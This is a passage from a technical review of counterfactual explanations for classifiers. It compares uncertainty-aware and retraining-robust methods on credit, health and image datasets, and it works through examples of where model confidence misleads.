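Sokol and colleagues used nine datasets, including COMPAS, the Titanic data and several about credit, housing and health, and kept only the continuous features. The model was an ensemble of 20 small neural networks trained with DARE, which regularises the networks' weights to improve uncertainty estimates.

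The four rival methods were CLUE, Growing Spheres, DiCE and FACE. Growing Spheres samples further and further from the original until the class changes. DiCE produces varied sets of counterfactuals, and FACE picks its counterfactuals from the training data. CLUE found counterfactuals only on COMPAS, which is unsurprising because it has no target class.

The table shows two of the datasets. FICO contains credit applications from homeowners. Distances are in units of median absolute deviation, averaged over the features and halved. Instability measures how much the counterfactual changes when the original input changes slightly. (The published tables mark higher values as better for this measure, but its formula and the paper's discussion both imply the reverse.)

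| Dataset | Method | Target probability (higher is better) | Distance from original (lower) | Share of features changed (lower) | Distance to nearest real example (lower) | Discriminativeness (higher) | Instability (lower) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | Growing Spheres | 0.40 | 24.8 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.81 | – |
| | DiCE | 0.61 | 29.1 | 0.46 | 2.43 | 0.75 | 7.89 |
| | FACE | 0.57 | 10.3 | 0.42 | 0 | 0.79 | 4.35 |
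| | CLUE | 0.66 | 22.2 | 1.00 | 10.2 | 0.68 | 5.04 |
| | Uncertainty only | 0.99 | 20.7 | 0.57 | 9.40 | 0.72 | 3.73 |
| | Uncertainty and distance | 0.56 | 12.5 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.82 | 2.34 |
| FICO | Growing Spheres | 0.51 | 3.35 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.72 | – |
| | DiCE | 0.75 | 3.67 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.72 | 0.94 |
| | FACE | 0.60 | 2.27 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.56 |
| | Uncertainty only | 0.98 | 5.38 | 1.00 | 3.50 | 0.71 | 1.54 |
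| | Uncertainty and distance | 0.66 | 2.59 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.84 |

The uncertainty-only version reached an average target probability of at least 0.95 on every dataset. Growing Spheres, which stops when the class changes, averaged between 0.40 and 0.53. The uncertainty-only version also had the best discriminativeness over all nine datasets combined, but not on each one, as the table shows.

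Its weakness was that its counterfactuals were far from both the original and real data. They were farthest on the breast-cancer data, averaging 782 units from the original and 780 from the nearest real example. At 782 units, features had moved on average by more than 1,500 times their median absolute deviation. A few features that barely vary could account for most of this distance, but no real tumour has such measurements. DiCE and FACE found counterfactuals within 2.5 units of the original on the same data.

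Adding the distance terms brought the counterfactuals closer on all nine datasets, and much closer on eight. On the bank data, for example, the distance fell from 170 to 2.1. On the breast-cancer data it was still 755. The share of features that the counterfactuals changed stayed almost the same.

The model was much less confident in its predictions for the closer counterfactuals. Averaged over the nine datasets, the target probability fell from 0.98 to 0.69, and on the Titanic data it was only 0.51. The two-stage design may contribute to this. The distance penalty switches on when the target probability reaches 0.5, so a strong penalty can pull the candidate back across the boundary, where the penalty switches off again. The target probability could then stay close to 0.5 until the search runs out of steps.

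### How distance-based measures affect the scores

Sokol and colleagues attribute part of the uncertainty-only version's poor results to the measures. Four of the six, all except target probability and the share of features changed, use the same distance function. This favours methods that minimise distance, as well as methods like FACE that select only training examples. FACE's distance to the nearest real example is therefore always zero.

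A general-purpose distance may also be a poor measure of how hard a change is, since it treats ageing from 30 to 40 the same as growing younger from 40 to 30. Scoring explainers by this distance would penalise any that use a more realistic measure of similarity where the two measures differ.

Discriminativeness also depends on distance, though less obviously. The measure trains a nearest-neighbour classifier on just two points, the original and the counterfactual, and tests it on the real examples of each class that lie closest to the original. Suppose the original is at 0 on a line, with examples of its own class at −1 and 1 and examples of the target class at 2 and 3. If the counterfactual is at 3, the classifier puts the dividing line at 1.5 and gets all four right. If the counterfactual is at 10, the dividing line moves to 5, the classifier assigns all four examples to the original's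 class, and accuracy drops to 0.5. A very distant counterfactual should therefore score 0.5, however unambiguous it is.

The published scores don't fit this formula. When Sokol and colleagues repeated the test with an ordinary ensemble, CLUE's counterfactuals for the customer-churn data were on average 3,896 units from the originals and had a discriminativeness of 0.884, the best of any method on that dataset. One possible explanation is that the formula requires an even split between the classes and the test examples didn't have one. Whatever the cause, the uncertainty-only version's lead on this measure is weak evidence that its counterfactuals are easy to tell from the other class.

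The bias in the measures doesn't fully explain the uncertainty-only version's poor results. Sokol and colleagues tuned their own method, CLUE and FACE to do well on average across these six measures, which gave some room to adapt the uncertainty-only version to them. And a counterfactual hundreds of units from any real example is implausible under almost any reasonable distance measure, yet the ensemble was confident about it. Sokol and colleagues point out that a linear model becomes more certain the further a point is from the decision boundary, even where there are no data. Neural networks can behave similarly far from their training examples, and if all members of an ensemble do so, their agreement doesn't show that a point resembles the training data.

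For future work, Sokol and colleagues suggest judging a change by how likely it is instead of by its distance. They would place a bell-shaped distribution around the current input, sample several candidates from it, keep the one with the highest target probability and repeat from there until the class changes. The distribution can account for features that tend to change together. If two features have unit variance and a correlation of 0.8, raising both by 1 is about 85 times as likely as raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1, although both changes cover the same Euclidean distance. The simple version is still symmetric, so it would not by itself rule out lowering a person's age.

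### Ensembles that agree too much

The framework only works if the ensemble's members disagree in unfamiliar regions. Sokol and colleagues repeated their experiments with an ordinary ensemble and an adversarially trained one of the kind Schut and colleagues recommend. In both, epistemic uncertainty appeared to be close to zero almost everywhere, so limiting it would rule out few if any candidates. On COMPAS with the ordinary ensemble, adding the plausibility or connectedness limit left the average distance unchanged at 17.063.

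If adversarially trained networks rarely disagree, the realism of the 2021 counterfactuals may come more from the networks' cleaner gradients than from epistemic uncertainty. This is only a possibility, because the datasets and networks differed.

DARE's more varied predictions did not reliably produce more realistic counterfactuals either. With the uncertainty-only version, DARE's counterfactuals were on average further from the nearest real example than the ordinary ensemble's on eight of the nine datasets. This may be partly because most of the searches with DARE also reached higher target probabilities and so had to move further. Sokol and colleagues conclude that the harder task is building models with reliable uncertainty estimates, and that explainers have become complicated partly to make up for models that lack them.

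### Uncertainty as reconstruction error

Other researchers use the word "uncertainty" for something that doesn't depend on the classifier. Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues (2024), in *QUCE*, train a variational autoencoder on the data and minimise

$$-\lambda_1\log F(y'\mid x')+\frac{\lambda_2}{2}\lVert x'-x\rVert^2+\lambda_3\,\mathcal{L}_\epsilon(x')$$

Here $F$ is the classifier's probability for the target class and $\mathcal{L}_\epsilon$ is the autoencoder's loss on the candidate. This loss combines the error in rebuilding the candidate with a penalty for codes that are unusual under the autoencoder's assumed distribution, so it measures how implausible the candidate is.

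The difference matters where classes overlap. Many real examples may lie there, so the autoencoder can reconstruct a candidate well, and QUCE then gives it low uncertainty even though a classifier may assign the two classes equal probability. Only QUCE's target-probability term guards against this ambiguity.

QUCE also explains the route from the original to the counterfactual. It stores every step of the search and adds up how much each feature's movement changed the classifier's output. These contributions sum to the total change in the target probability. To show how far a user should trust them, QUCE shifts each feature of the counterfactual up and down by its reconstruction error and recalculates the contributions. If a feature has a value of 15 and the autoencoder rebuilds it as 14, QUCE recalculates with values of 14 and 16.

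Duell and colleagues tested QUCE on five synthetic datasets about cancer survival, one about COVID infection rates and the Wisconsin breast-cancer data. On all seven, its counterfactuals had a lower autoencoder loss than those from DiCE and AGI, an adversarial method. For the lung-cancer test cases, the loss was 0.93 for QUCE, 1.95 for DiCE and 1.68 for AGI. Since QUCE minimises this loss and the others don't, the result mainly confirms that its search works.

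Duell and colleagues also drew a straight line from each original to the counterfactual that QUCE had found. On test data, the average loss along the line was almost the same as along QUCE's curved path (0.83 and 0.82 for lung cancer), and for rectal cancer it was slightly lower. Nearly all the benefit therefore came from the choice of counterfactual rather than the path to it.

*Explanation Types Revisited* (2026) uses a third meaning of uncertainty, the width of an interval around a calibrated prediction, to choose among counterfactuals that an existing explainer has produced. One candidate might have a target probability of 0.80 with an interval from 0.60 to 0.90, and another 0.75 with an interval from 0.72 to 0.78. The second is less confident but more certain, and a setting controls how much confidence the user will give up for a narrower interval.

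### Withholding explanations for unfamiliar inputs

The methods so far use uncertainty to judge the counterfactual. In *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition*, Zhu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) instead use the model's uncertainty about the original input to choose the kind of explanation. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the user gets no explanation, only a warning that the model lacks relevant training data. Otherwise, the user gets a counterfactual if aleatoric uncertainty is high and a list of the most important features if it is low.

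They reasoned that an input in a region where classes overlap has examples of another class nearby, so a small change is enough to reach one. Far from any overlap, counterfactuals require larger changes, but feature importance should be more stable. To test the first claim, they defined the counterfactual as the nearest training example of another class and correlated its distance from the original input with that input's aleatoric uncertainty on ten datasets.

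With an uncertainty estimate based on each input's seven nearest neighbours, the rank correlation was negative every time, from −0.45 to −0.89. Much of this follows from the definitions, because if the seven neighbours include more than one class, the nearest example of another class must be among them. The entropy decomposition, computed from a random forest, avoids this overlap. Its correlations were weaker, with eight negative, some only slightly, and two positive (0.15 and 0.30).

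The second claim also depended on how uncertainty was estimated. Zhu and colleagues measured how much feature-importance scores changed when the input changed slightly, and they expected more change where aleatoric uncertainty was high. With the neighbour-based estimate, excluding the 30% of inputs with the highest epistemic uncertainty strengthened this relationship on eight datasets and left it unchanged on two. With the random forest, it strengthened the relationship on four datasets and weakened it on five.

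The evidence for withholding counterfactuals is a single example. Zhu and colleagues trained a digit classifier on only 2,000 MNIST images and picked the test image with the highest epistemic uncertainty, and its counterfactual made no sense to a reader. They also plotted how many explanations each threshold would reject, but the plot doesn't show whether the rejected explanations were worse than the rest.

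The counterfactual needs its own check even when the original input has been screened. A search can start from a familiar loan application and end at one unlike any in the data. The nearest example of another class may also lie in the same region of class overlap as the original. Zhu and colleagues' procedure would present that example as an attainable change, while Sokol and colleagues' discriminativeness limit would reject it as ambiguous.

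## 2021 to 2026: what confidence costs in closeness, and what it buys

Confident counterfactuals usually lie further from the original input than borderline ones. The 2021 search's counterfactuals, for example, were more than twice as far away as JSMA's. The extra distance is worthwhile to someone who has to make the change only if it brings a benefit. One possible benefit, which researchers have tested, is that the counterfactual still gets the target class after the model is retrained.

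### The price in a logistic model

The linear loan model is a logistic model, which means that its score equals the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, of the predicted probability $p$. Since raising the score by $m$ takes a step of length $m/\lVert w\rVert$, the shortest move from a starting probability $p_0$ to a target probability $p$ is

$$d(p)=\frac{1}{\lVert w\rVert}\left[\ln\frac{p}{1-p}-\ln\frac{p_0}{1-p_0}\right]$$

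Suppose an applicant starts at $p_0=0.2$, where the log-odds are −1.39, and the weight vector has length 2:

| Target probability | Log-odds | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 1.79 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 2.99 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 4.15 |

Each tenfold cut in the remaining doubt (one minus the model's confidence) adds about 1.2 to the counterfactual's distance from the original input, so the distance needed for each extra percentage point of confidence rises steeply. Raising confidence from 0.50 to 0.51 adds 0.02, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 adds 0.35.

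The distance from the boundary to the target probability is the same for everyone, so it is proportionally largest for people who only just missed. An applicant who starts at a probability of 0.45 is 0.10 from the boundary but 2.40 from a probability of 0.99, 24 times as far.

### Why deep networks can break the pattern

In a logistic model, continuing past the boundary in the same direction always raises the confidence. A deep network has a bent boundary, so moving away from one part of it can lead towards another. For example, suppose a network has one input $x$, and its log-odds for the target class are $-2+2x-4\max(0,x-2)$. Starting from $x=0$, the prediction changes to the target class at $x=1$. The log-odds peak at $x=2$, where they equal 2 (a probability of 0.88), and then fall until the prediction changes back at $x=3$. A counterfactual at 2.9 has a probability of 0.55, the same as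 one at 1.1, and no input reaches 0.9.

*Consistent Counterfactuals for Deep Models* (Black, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2021) proves a general version of this for networks with one hidden layer. If two separate pieces of boundary satisfy a mild geometric condition, there is always a point that is no closer to the first piece but lies on the second. Distance is a dependable guide to safety only when the two pieces are the same, as in a linear model.

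In every model, requiring a higher target probability cannot bring the closest counterfactual nearer to the original input, because every input with a target probability of at least 0.99 also has one of at least 0.9. The distance can stay the same. For instance, if a decision tree's probability jumps from 0.3 to 0.95 at a single split, the same input can be the closest for thresholds of both 0.5 and 0.9. An approximate search can still return a closer counterfactual under a stricter threshold, because the change may send it along a better route.

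### Penalty, threshold or constraint

A weighted penalty minimises the distance plus $\lambda$ times the prediction loss. The user sets an exchange rate between the two and finds out the final confidence afterwards. For the logistic model with cross-entropy loss and ordinary Euclidean distance, the search stops where one more unit of distance saves exactly one unit of weighted loss:

$$p=1-\frac{1}{\lambda\lVert w\rVert}$$

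With $\lambda=5$, the result is 0.9 if the weight vector has length 2 but 0.8 if it has length 1, so the same setting gives different levels of confidence for different models. With squared distance, which TraCE uses, it also gives lower confidence to applicants who have further to go. At $\lambda=5$ and a length of 2, someone who starts at 0.2 ends at 0.75, while someone who starts at 0.02 ends at 0.58.

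A stopping threshold, as in the 2021 search, lets the user set the minimum confidence directly. The counterfactual's distance from the original input still depends on the route and the step size, and the search may miss a much closer acceptable point.

A hard constraint also sets a minimum confidence, but the search is for the closest input that meets it. If the solver is exact, as in CONFEX, the user learns how far the input must move to meet the chosen minimum, or that no input meets it. Exact solvers only work for fairly small models, so many methods use a hard constraint but search for a solution approximately. Users who know how much they can change may prefer to limit the distance and look for the most confident counterfactual within that limit.

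### Does distance or confidence predict survival?

Black and colleagues used six tabular datasets to test whether counterfactuals survive retraining. For each dataset, they trained a base network, generated counterfactuals with five methods, and then trained 100 more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. In a second test, the extra networks differed only in which single training example was left out. A counterfactual fails on a new network if that network gives it a different class than the base network did.

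Their method, Stable Neighbor Search (SNS), starts from an existing counterfactual and searches nearby for a point where the network is confident and its output changes slowly. In practice, it maximises the average confidence at ten points on a straight line from the all-zero input to the candidate. The table shows the effect of adding SNS to a standard search for close counterfactuals when the network is retrained with only its starting weights changed.

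| Dataset | Standard search: failures | Distance | With SNS: failures | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 56% | 4.49 | 6% | 6.23 |
| Seizure | 77% | 8.23 | 13% | 9.60 |
| Cardiotocography | 49% | 0.06 | 0% | 0.21 |
| Warfarin dosing | 30% | 0.54 | 0% | 0.90 |
| HELOC (FICO's home-credit data) | 61% | 0.11 | 0% | 1.71 |
| Taiwanese Credit | 72% | 2.65 | 4% | 4.68 |

Distance grew by a factor ranging from 1.17 on the Seizure data to about 16 on HELOC. Distance alone was a poor predictor of failure. Across all the counterfactuals from the five methods, a linear regression on distance explained between 1% and 17% of the variation in failure rates. On German Credit, SNS produced closer counterfactuals that failed less often when it started from a different search. Their distance was 3.03 and 12% failed, compared with 4.49 and 56% for the standard search in the table.

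The correlation is weak partly because deep networks have bent boundaries, but also because total distance includes the distance to the boundary, which differs from person to person. In the logistic example, an applicant who starts at 0.2 and moves one unit ends at 0.65, while one who starts at 0.45 and moves the same distance ends at 0.86. The boundary can move much further before it reaches the second applicant.

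The case for confidence is less direct. Black and colleagues prove a limit on how much retraining a network's last layer can change its local gradients. The limit depends on both the network's confidence and how quickly its output can change nearby. They acknowledge that this doesn't directly limit the failure rate. SNS also combines these two factors, so its success doesn't show how much confidence would achieve alone.

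Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, argue that high confidence at a single point is not enough, because a network can be confident about a point that lies close to its boundary. They sample $k$ points $x_i$ around the counterfactual $x'$ and compute its stability from the model's target probabilities $m$:

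$$\hat R(x')=\frac1k\sum_{i=1}^{k}\Big(m(x_i)-\big|m(x')-m(x_i)\big|\Big)$$

Suppose two counterfactuals both have a probability of 0.95. If three points near the first have probabilities of 0.94, 0.96 and 0.93, its stability is 0.93. If three points near the second have probabilities of 0.97, 0.60 and 0.50, its stability is 0.42. Both counterfactuals would meet a confidence threshold of 0.9, but only the first would meet a stability threshold of 0.8.

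The T-Rex:I search starts from any counterfactual and follows the gradient of stability until stability passes a threshold. On HELOC, the average distance rose from 0.11 to 0.29, and the share of counterfactuals that survived retraining with new starting weights rose from 13.5% to 98.5%. On German Credit, the distance rose from 0.48 to 1.20 and survival from 26.6% to 99.2%.

### What the guarantees cover

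Hamman and colleagues prove that a sufficiently stable counterfactual will probably survive retraining, but their proof uses a stricter version of stability than their experiments do. The stricter version replaces the difference in probabilities with the distance to each sampled point, multiplied by a limit on how steep any retrained model can be. This can be very demanding. With 20 features and their usual sampling width of 0.1, the average sampled point is about 0.44 away. A steepness limit of 2 would subtract 0.88 from the stability, so no counterfactual could score above 0.12.

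The proof also assumes that retraining leaves the average prediction for every input unchanged, which may not be true if the population of applicants changes. Some assumption of this kind is unavoidable, because for any counterfactual, someone could build a very similar model that rejects it.

BetaRCE, from Stępka, Stefanowski and Lango (2024), in *Counterfactual Explanations with Probabilistic Guarantees on their Robustness to Model Change*, lets the user set the survival probability itself. It works with any type of model:

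1. The user says what kinds of retraining to expect, such as new data samples or different network sizes.
2. The program trains a set of models with such changes, 32 in the experiments.
3. For each candidate, it counts how many of these models give the target class, and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the true survival probability.
4. It searches outwards from an existing counterfactual for the closest candidate whose estimate reaches the chosen level.

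With 32 models and 95% statistical confidence, a required survival probability of 0.9 means that all 32 must predict the same class, because a single different prediction lowers the estimate to about 0.88. The test counts only the predicted class, so a candidate could pass with every model only 55% confident.

Similar gains in survival can require very different increases in distance. When the new models were trained on resampled data, a setting of 0.9 raised survival on a diabetes dataset from 85.2% to 93.7% and increased the distance by 19%. On HELOC, survival rose from 79.4% to 88.0%, slightly below the guaranteed level of 90%, and the distance increased by 62%. Stępka and colleagues note that the guarantee doesn't cover types of retraining the user failed to anticipate, although survival was often still above the chosen level.

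A 2026 method sets a minimum confidence as well as a maximum variance among the predictions of a Bayesian network. Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, prove that if the original confidence is $p_1$, the confidence after an update, $p_2$, satisfies

$$p_2\ge p_1-2\sqrt{D/2}$$

where $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the update changes the distribution over the network's weights. A counterfactual with a confidence of 0.95 is certain to stay above 0.5 if $D$ is at most 0.101. Raising the confidence to 0.99 increases that limit only to 0.120, and complete certainty would increase it only to 0.125. In the logistic example, the step from 0.95 to 0.99 costs another 0.83 in distance, so this guarantee gives little reason to take it. The bound is also looser than necessary. Probabilities lie between 0 and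 1, so the factor of 2 in front of the square root could be 1, which would raise the limit at 0.95 to 0.405.

Duell and Fan tested the bound on very small updates. They added 1% of the training data at a time and adjusted only the last layer, with a tiny learning rate. In their breast-cancer example, $D$ stayed below 0.0005 and the confidence stayed above 0.99. Larger learning rates made the bound much less informative, so it offers little assurance to someone whose bank retrains its model from scratch.

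### The same retrained models for every method

Each of these papers used its own retrained models, so their survival rates aren't comparable. Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026), in *Robust to Which Model Change?*, tested six methods designed to find counterfactuals that survive model changes, and two simpler methods, on the same models. For each of 20 base networks on four datasets, they made 200 changed versions in eight ways, including new starting weights, resampled data, flipped labels and different network sizes. The table gives the average survival rate over all eight kinds of change for six of the methods, with RobX at two settings.

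| Method | HELOC: survival | Distance | Breast cancer: survival | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 method | 52.1% | 0.44 | 67.8% | 1.16 |
| APΔS | 94.7% | 0.36 | 58.5% | 0.69 |
| Nearest training example | 83.1% | 0.86 | 94.8% | 1.55 |
| BetaRCE | 97.8% | 0.92 | 97.0% | 1.86 |
| RNCE | 99.2% | 0.95 | 98.5% | 1.57 |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 100% | 0.96 | 99.9% | 1.92 |
| RobX, strict threshold | 100% | 1.37 | 100% | 2.62 |

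RobX takes a similar approach to T-Rex:I, requiring a high average probability and little variation among points around the counterfactual. On HELOC, its strict threshold produced counterfactuals 43% more distant than its moderate threshold did, with no measurable gain in survival.

APΔS and RNCE both certify counterfactuals against small changes to a network's weights. On the breast-cancer data, 94% of APΔS counterfactuals stayed valid after such changes, but only 11% did after training from new starting weights. The certificates cover the mildest kind of change in the benchmark. It altered 0.95% of the models' test predictions, while retraining on resampled data altered 4.9%. RNCE also did well under retraining, but Kostrzewa and Zięba point out that its certificate doesn't guarantee this.

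On HELOC, APΔS did better than the 2017 method on both survival and distance. Some of the extra distance that survival seems to require may therefore come from inefficient searches.

### When noise moves the counterfactual

Another way to test dependability is to retrain the model, generate a new counterfactual for the same person and see how much the advice changes. In *The Impact of Machine Learning Uncertainty on the Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Christodoulou and Sun (2026) did this with about 100,000 counterfactuals across six synthetic datasets and three real ones: German Credit, Adult Income and Give Me Some Credit.

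They combined logistic regression (ordinary and Bayesian), random forests and neural networks with four counterfactual generators: an exact integer-programming method, DiCE, NICE (which uses nearby training examples) and a reinforcement-learning method. To increase aleatoric uncertainty, they added random noise to the features and flipped some of the labels. They then measured how far each counterfactual had moved from its low-noise version, relative to the size of that version's feature values.

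On two of the more complex synthetic datasets, a 25% fall in accuracy doubled or tripled the shift. On Adult Income, the random forest's accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.80, and the median shift with NICE rose from 36 to 46, or 28% (the paper gives 22%). Christodoulou and Sun call such changes disproportionate, but percentage growth in the shift is hard to compare with a percentage loss of accuracy. The shift is zero by definition at the lowest noise level, so its percentage growth depends on which noise level is used as the baseline.

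Some of the movement probably came from the generators. With logistic regression on the simplest synthetic dataset, the median shift at low noise was 0.00 for both the exact method and NICE, but 0.82 for DiCE, which used random search. For one person in the Adult Income dataset, the ages in DiCE's counterfactuals were 25, 25, 61 and 19 at successive noise levels. Running DiCE repeatedly on an unchanged model would show how much of this was due to noise in the data.

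No combination of model and generator was the most stable in every case, and more accurate models did not always produce more stable counterfactuals. At the highest noise levels on Give Me Some Credit, the random forest was more accurate than the neural network, but its NICE counterfactuals moved further. In Bayesian logistic regression, using the full range of plausible weights was not significantly better than using their average.

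There is less evidence on epistemic uncertainty. It comes from one synthetic dataset, where the researchers left out some relevant features or added less regular noise. Most counterfactuals moved only slightly more than under aleatoric uncertainty alone.

All four generators look for close counterfactuals, so the study doesn't show whether confident ones would move less. Counterfactuals can also move without the old ones failing. The suggested route to approval may change after retraining, while the new model still accepts someone who followed the old advice.

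### A short risky change or a long safe one

A longer change demands more effort, but a borderline one may fail after the person has made it. CROCE, a method from Kostrzewa, Zieba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, makes this choice explicit. It trains 40 models on resampled data and learns what real inputs look like at each level of their average target probability. It then searches for a close counterfactual that looks typical of inputs at or above a level the user sets. (They describe this level as the share of models that agree, although it is an average probability.)

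The table shows their results for a neural network on HELOC, tested on 30 models, each trained on a different sample of new data. The first row is PPCEF, a similar method without the agreement requirement. The last column is distance divided by survival, which gives the distance travelled per success if a failed attempt achieves nothing.

| Minimum average probability | Distance | Survival | Distance per success |
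|---|---|---|---|
| None (PPCEF) | 1.79 | 65.4% | 2.74 |
| 0.70 | 2.20 | 92.9% | 2.36 |
| 0.80 | 2.56 | 96.6% | 2.64 |
| 0.90 | 3.25 | 97.7% | 3.32 |

The first 0.40 of extra distance raised survival by 27.5 percentage points, while the last 0.69 raised it by only 1.1. Kostrzewa and colleagues also found that settings between 0.7 and 0.8 gave most of the gain. Judging by the last column, a moderate requirement is better than either no requirement or a strict one. However, the method has no formal guarantee, and the best setting could differ for other data.

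An applicant loses little by trying the shorter change first if their progress still counts after a refusal. For example, if they raise their income to £45,000 and are refused again, they may need only another £1,000. Someone who can apply only once, or who has to pay for a training course before applying, has more reason to choose the safer option.

Another option is to give people some room for error. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes a 2024 method that returns a region of valid counterfactuals instead of a single point.

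The retraining experiments compared distances and survival rates, so they don't show which option people prefer. The user studies by Antorán and colleagues and by Le and colleagues don't show this either, because they tested whether explanations helped people predict a model's confidence. BetaRCE and CROCE let users choose, but users can choose sensibly only after seeing both the distance and the chance of failure. A study of preferences would need to show people both figures and ask which change they would attempt.

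## 2018 to 2026: does a confident counterfactual describe the model or the world?

Retraining tests compare a model only with other models. If 200 retrained networks all approve an applicant with an income of £45,000, they may have learned the same mistake from the same records. A confident counterfactual can mislead people about the world in three ways. The model may be confident about inputs unlike any in its data, an image generator may have supplied the realistic details, or the change may alter the prediction without altering the real outcome.

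### Confidence far from the data

Many neural networks become almost certain of their answer when an input is far enough from the training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove this for ReLU networks in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. A ReLU network divides the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

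Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$, which moves it along a straight line away from the origin. The regions are convex, so a line that leaves one cannot re-enter it. Since there are finitely many regions, the line must eventually enter one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of class $k$ is

$$f_k(\alpha x)=\alpha\,\langle v_k,x\rangle+a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are fixed. The class whose logit rises fastest pulls further and further ahead of the others, and its softmax probability approaches 1. The only exceptions are ties for the fastest rise, which occur in almost no direction unless two classes have identical weights.

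Suppose that in the last region the logit for approving a loan is $0.5\alpha-3$ and the logit for refusing it is $0.2\alpha+1$. The log-odds of approval are then $0.3\alpha-4$, so the probability is 0.88 at $\alpha=20$ and 0.993 at $\alpha=30$, even if no applicant in the data was near either point. Temperature scaling only increases the $\alpha$ at which the model becomes confident. With a temperature of 2, the probability reaches 0.99 at about $\alpha=44$ instead of $\alpha=29$.

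Hein and colleagues measured how far an input has to go in practice by multiplying images of random noise until a classifier was 99.9% confident about them. The median factor was 1.5 for a classifier of MNIST digits and between 8 and 28 for three classifiers of small photographs. Real pixels have a maximum brightness, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to images. But when the researchers forced the enlarged values back into the valid range, the classifiers were still more than 95% confident about nearly all the images.

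Features such as income have no such maximum, so a search that rewards confidence, with little or no penalty for distance, can gain confidence just by moving further away. This may be why the uncertainty-only search of Sokol and colleagues ended up hundreds of units from any real tumour.

Some other classifiers don't have this fault. A radial basis function network scores an input by its similarity to stored examples, and far from all of them it gives every class about the same probability. For ordinary networks, Hein and colleagues proposed adding noise images to the training data and penalising the highest confidence the network reaches near each one. This lowered a digit classifier's average confidence on pictures of clothing from 0.65 to 0.24, while its test error rose from 0.51% to 0.66%. On handwritten letters, confidence fell only from 0.82 to 0.75. An unrealistic counterfactual that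 began as a real digit probably resembles the letters more than it resembles noise, so this kind of training may not help much.

### When an ensemble shares the fault

Disagreement among the networks in an ensemble is meant to reveal unfamiliar inputs. *Know Your Limits* (Ulmer and Cinà, 2020) examines what happens to that disagreement when one feature grows without limit and the others stay fixed. If every logit of every network responds to each feature in the last region the input enters, each network's prediction converges to a fixed value. The ensemble's entropy and epistemic uncertainty then converge too, and no longer indicate how far the input is from the data.

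The fixed value can be high or low. Each network is usually almost certain of one class. If all ten members of an ensemble choose approval, both kinds of uncertainty are close to zero. If three of them choose refusal instead, aleatoric uncertainty stays close to zero but epistemic uncertainty rises to 0.88 bits. An ensemble therefore has the same fault as a single network where its members all extend the same trend beyond the data. For example, if borrowers with higher incomes were more likely to repay throughout the bank's records, every member may approve an applicant who enters an income of £10 million.

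The threshold of 0.99 that Schut and colleagues used gives some protection. Far from the data, each of their 50 networks would give the target class a probability near 0 or 1, so if even one gave a probability near 0, the average would be at most about 0.98. But a search that increases the average probability will tend to move towards points where the networks agree.

On a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents, Ulmer and Cinà found that an ordinary ensemble had large open areas of constant uncertainty. These areas were less apparent when training encouraged the ensemble's members to differ. They conclude that diverse networks could in theory recognise unfamiliar inputs but often fail to do so reliably. This fits the experiments of Sokol and colleagues, in which more varied networks did not consistently give more realistic counterfactuals.

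### Trust scores as an outside check

A measure that ignores the model's probabilities avoids this problem. Delaney, Greene and Keane (2021), in *Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Detection for Counterfactual Explanations*, recommend the trust score, which compares distances to the training data:

$$\text{trust score}=\frac{\text{distance to the nearest other class}}{\text{distance to the predicted class}}$$

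They measured the distance to a class as the distance to its tenth-nearest training example. An image that is 6 units from the predicted class and 9 from the nearest other class scores 1.5. A score below 1 means another class is closer.

The score was tested on a network that was trained on MNIST digits and then shown pictures of clothing. The network often classified shirts as 8s with about 99% confidence, and it classified one pair of trousers as a 7 with 99.2% confidence. The trousers had a trust score of 0.91, and the clothing images averaged 0.97. Images that a separate outlier test did not flag as outliers averaged 1.32.

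Unlike a network's confidence, the trust score falls towards 1 as an input moves far from the data. Suppose the predicted class sits at 10 on a line and the other class at 0. A point at 12 scores 12/2 = 6, while a point at 110 scores 110/100 = 1.1. But an ambiguous image halfway between two classes also scores about 1, so a score near 1 could mean that a counterfactual is either ambiguous or unrealistic.

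Delaney and colleagues then generated counterfactuals for the 107 test digits that their network had misclassified. Retrieving the nearest training image from another class gave the best average trust score, 1.18. The 2017 method scored 1.02, almost the same as the original images, because it had barely changed them. Van Looveren and Klaise's method scored 0.98, and its images were often blurry.

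This ranking is partly built in, because a retrieved training image is bound to lie close to its own class. None of the three methods was set to produce high confidence either; the researchers ran the 2017 method with a target probability of 0.5, for instance. The clothing test is better evidence that trust scores would catch a confident but unrealistic counterfactual, though clothing is easier to distinguish from real digits than a badly altered digit would be.

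### Faithfulness and plausibility

Searching the latent space of a generative model keeps a counterfactual realistic, but the realism may come from the generator rather than the model being explained. Altmeyer and colleagues call a counterfactual plausible if it very probably belongs among real inputs of the target class, and faithful if it very probably belongs among the inputs that the model has learned to associate with that class. A counterfactual can be both only to the extent that the model has learned what the real class looks like.

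Elsewhere in research on explanations, "plausible" means convincing to people. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes this usage from Jacovi and Goldberg, who distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, defined as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's actual reasoning. They stress that an explanation can have either quality without the other.

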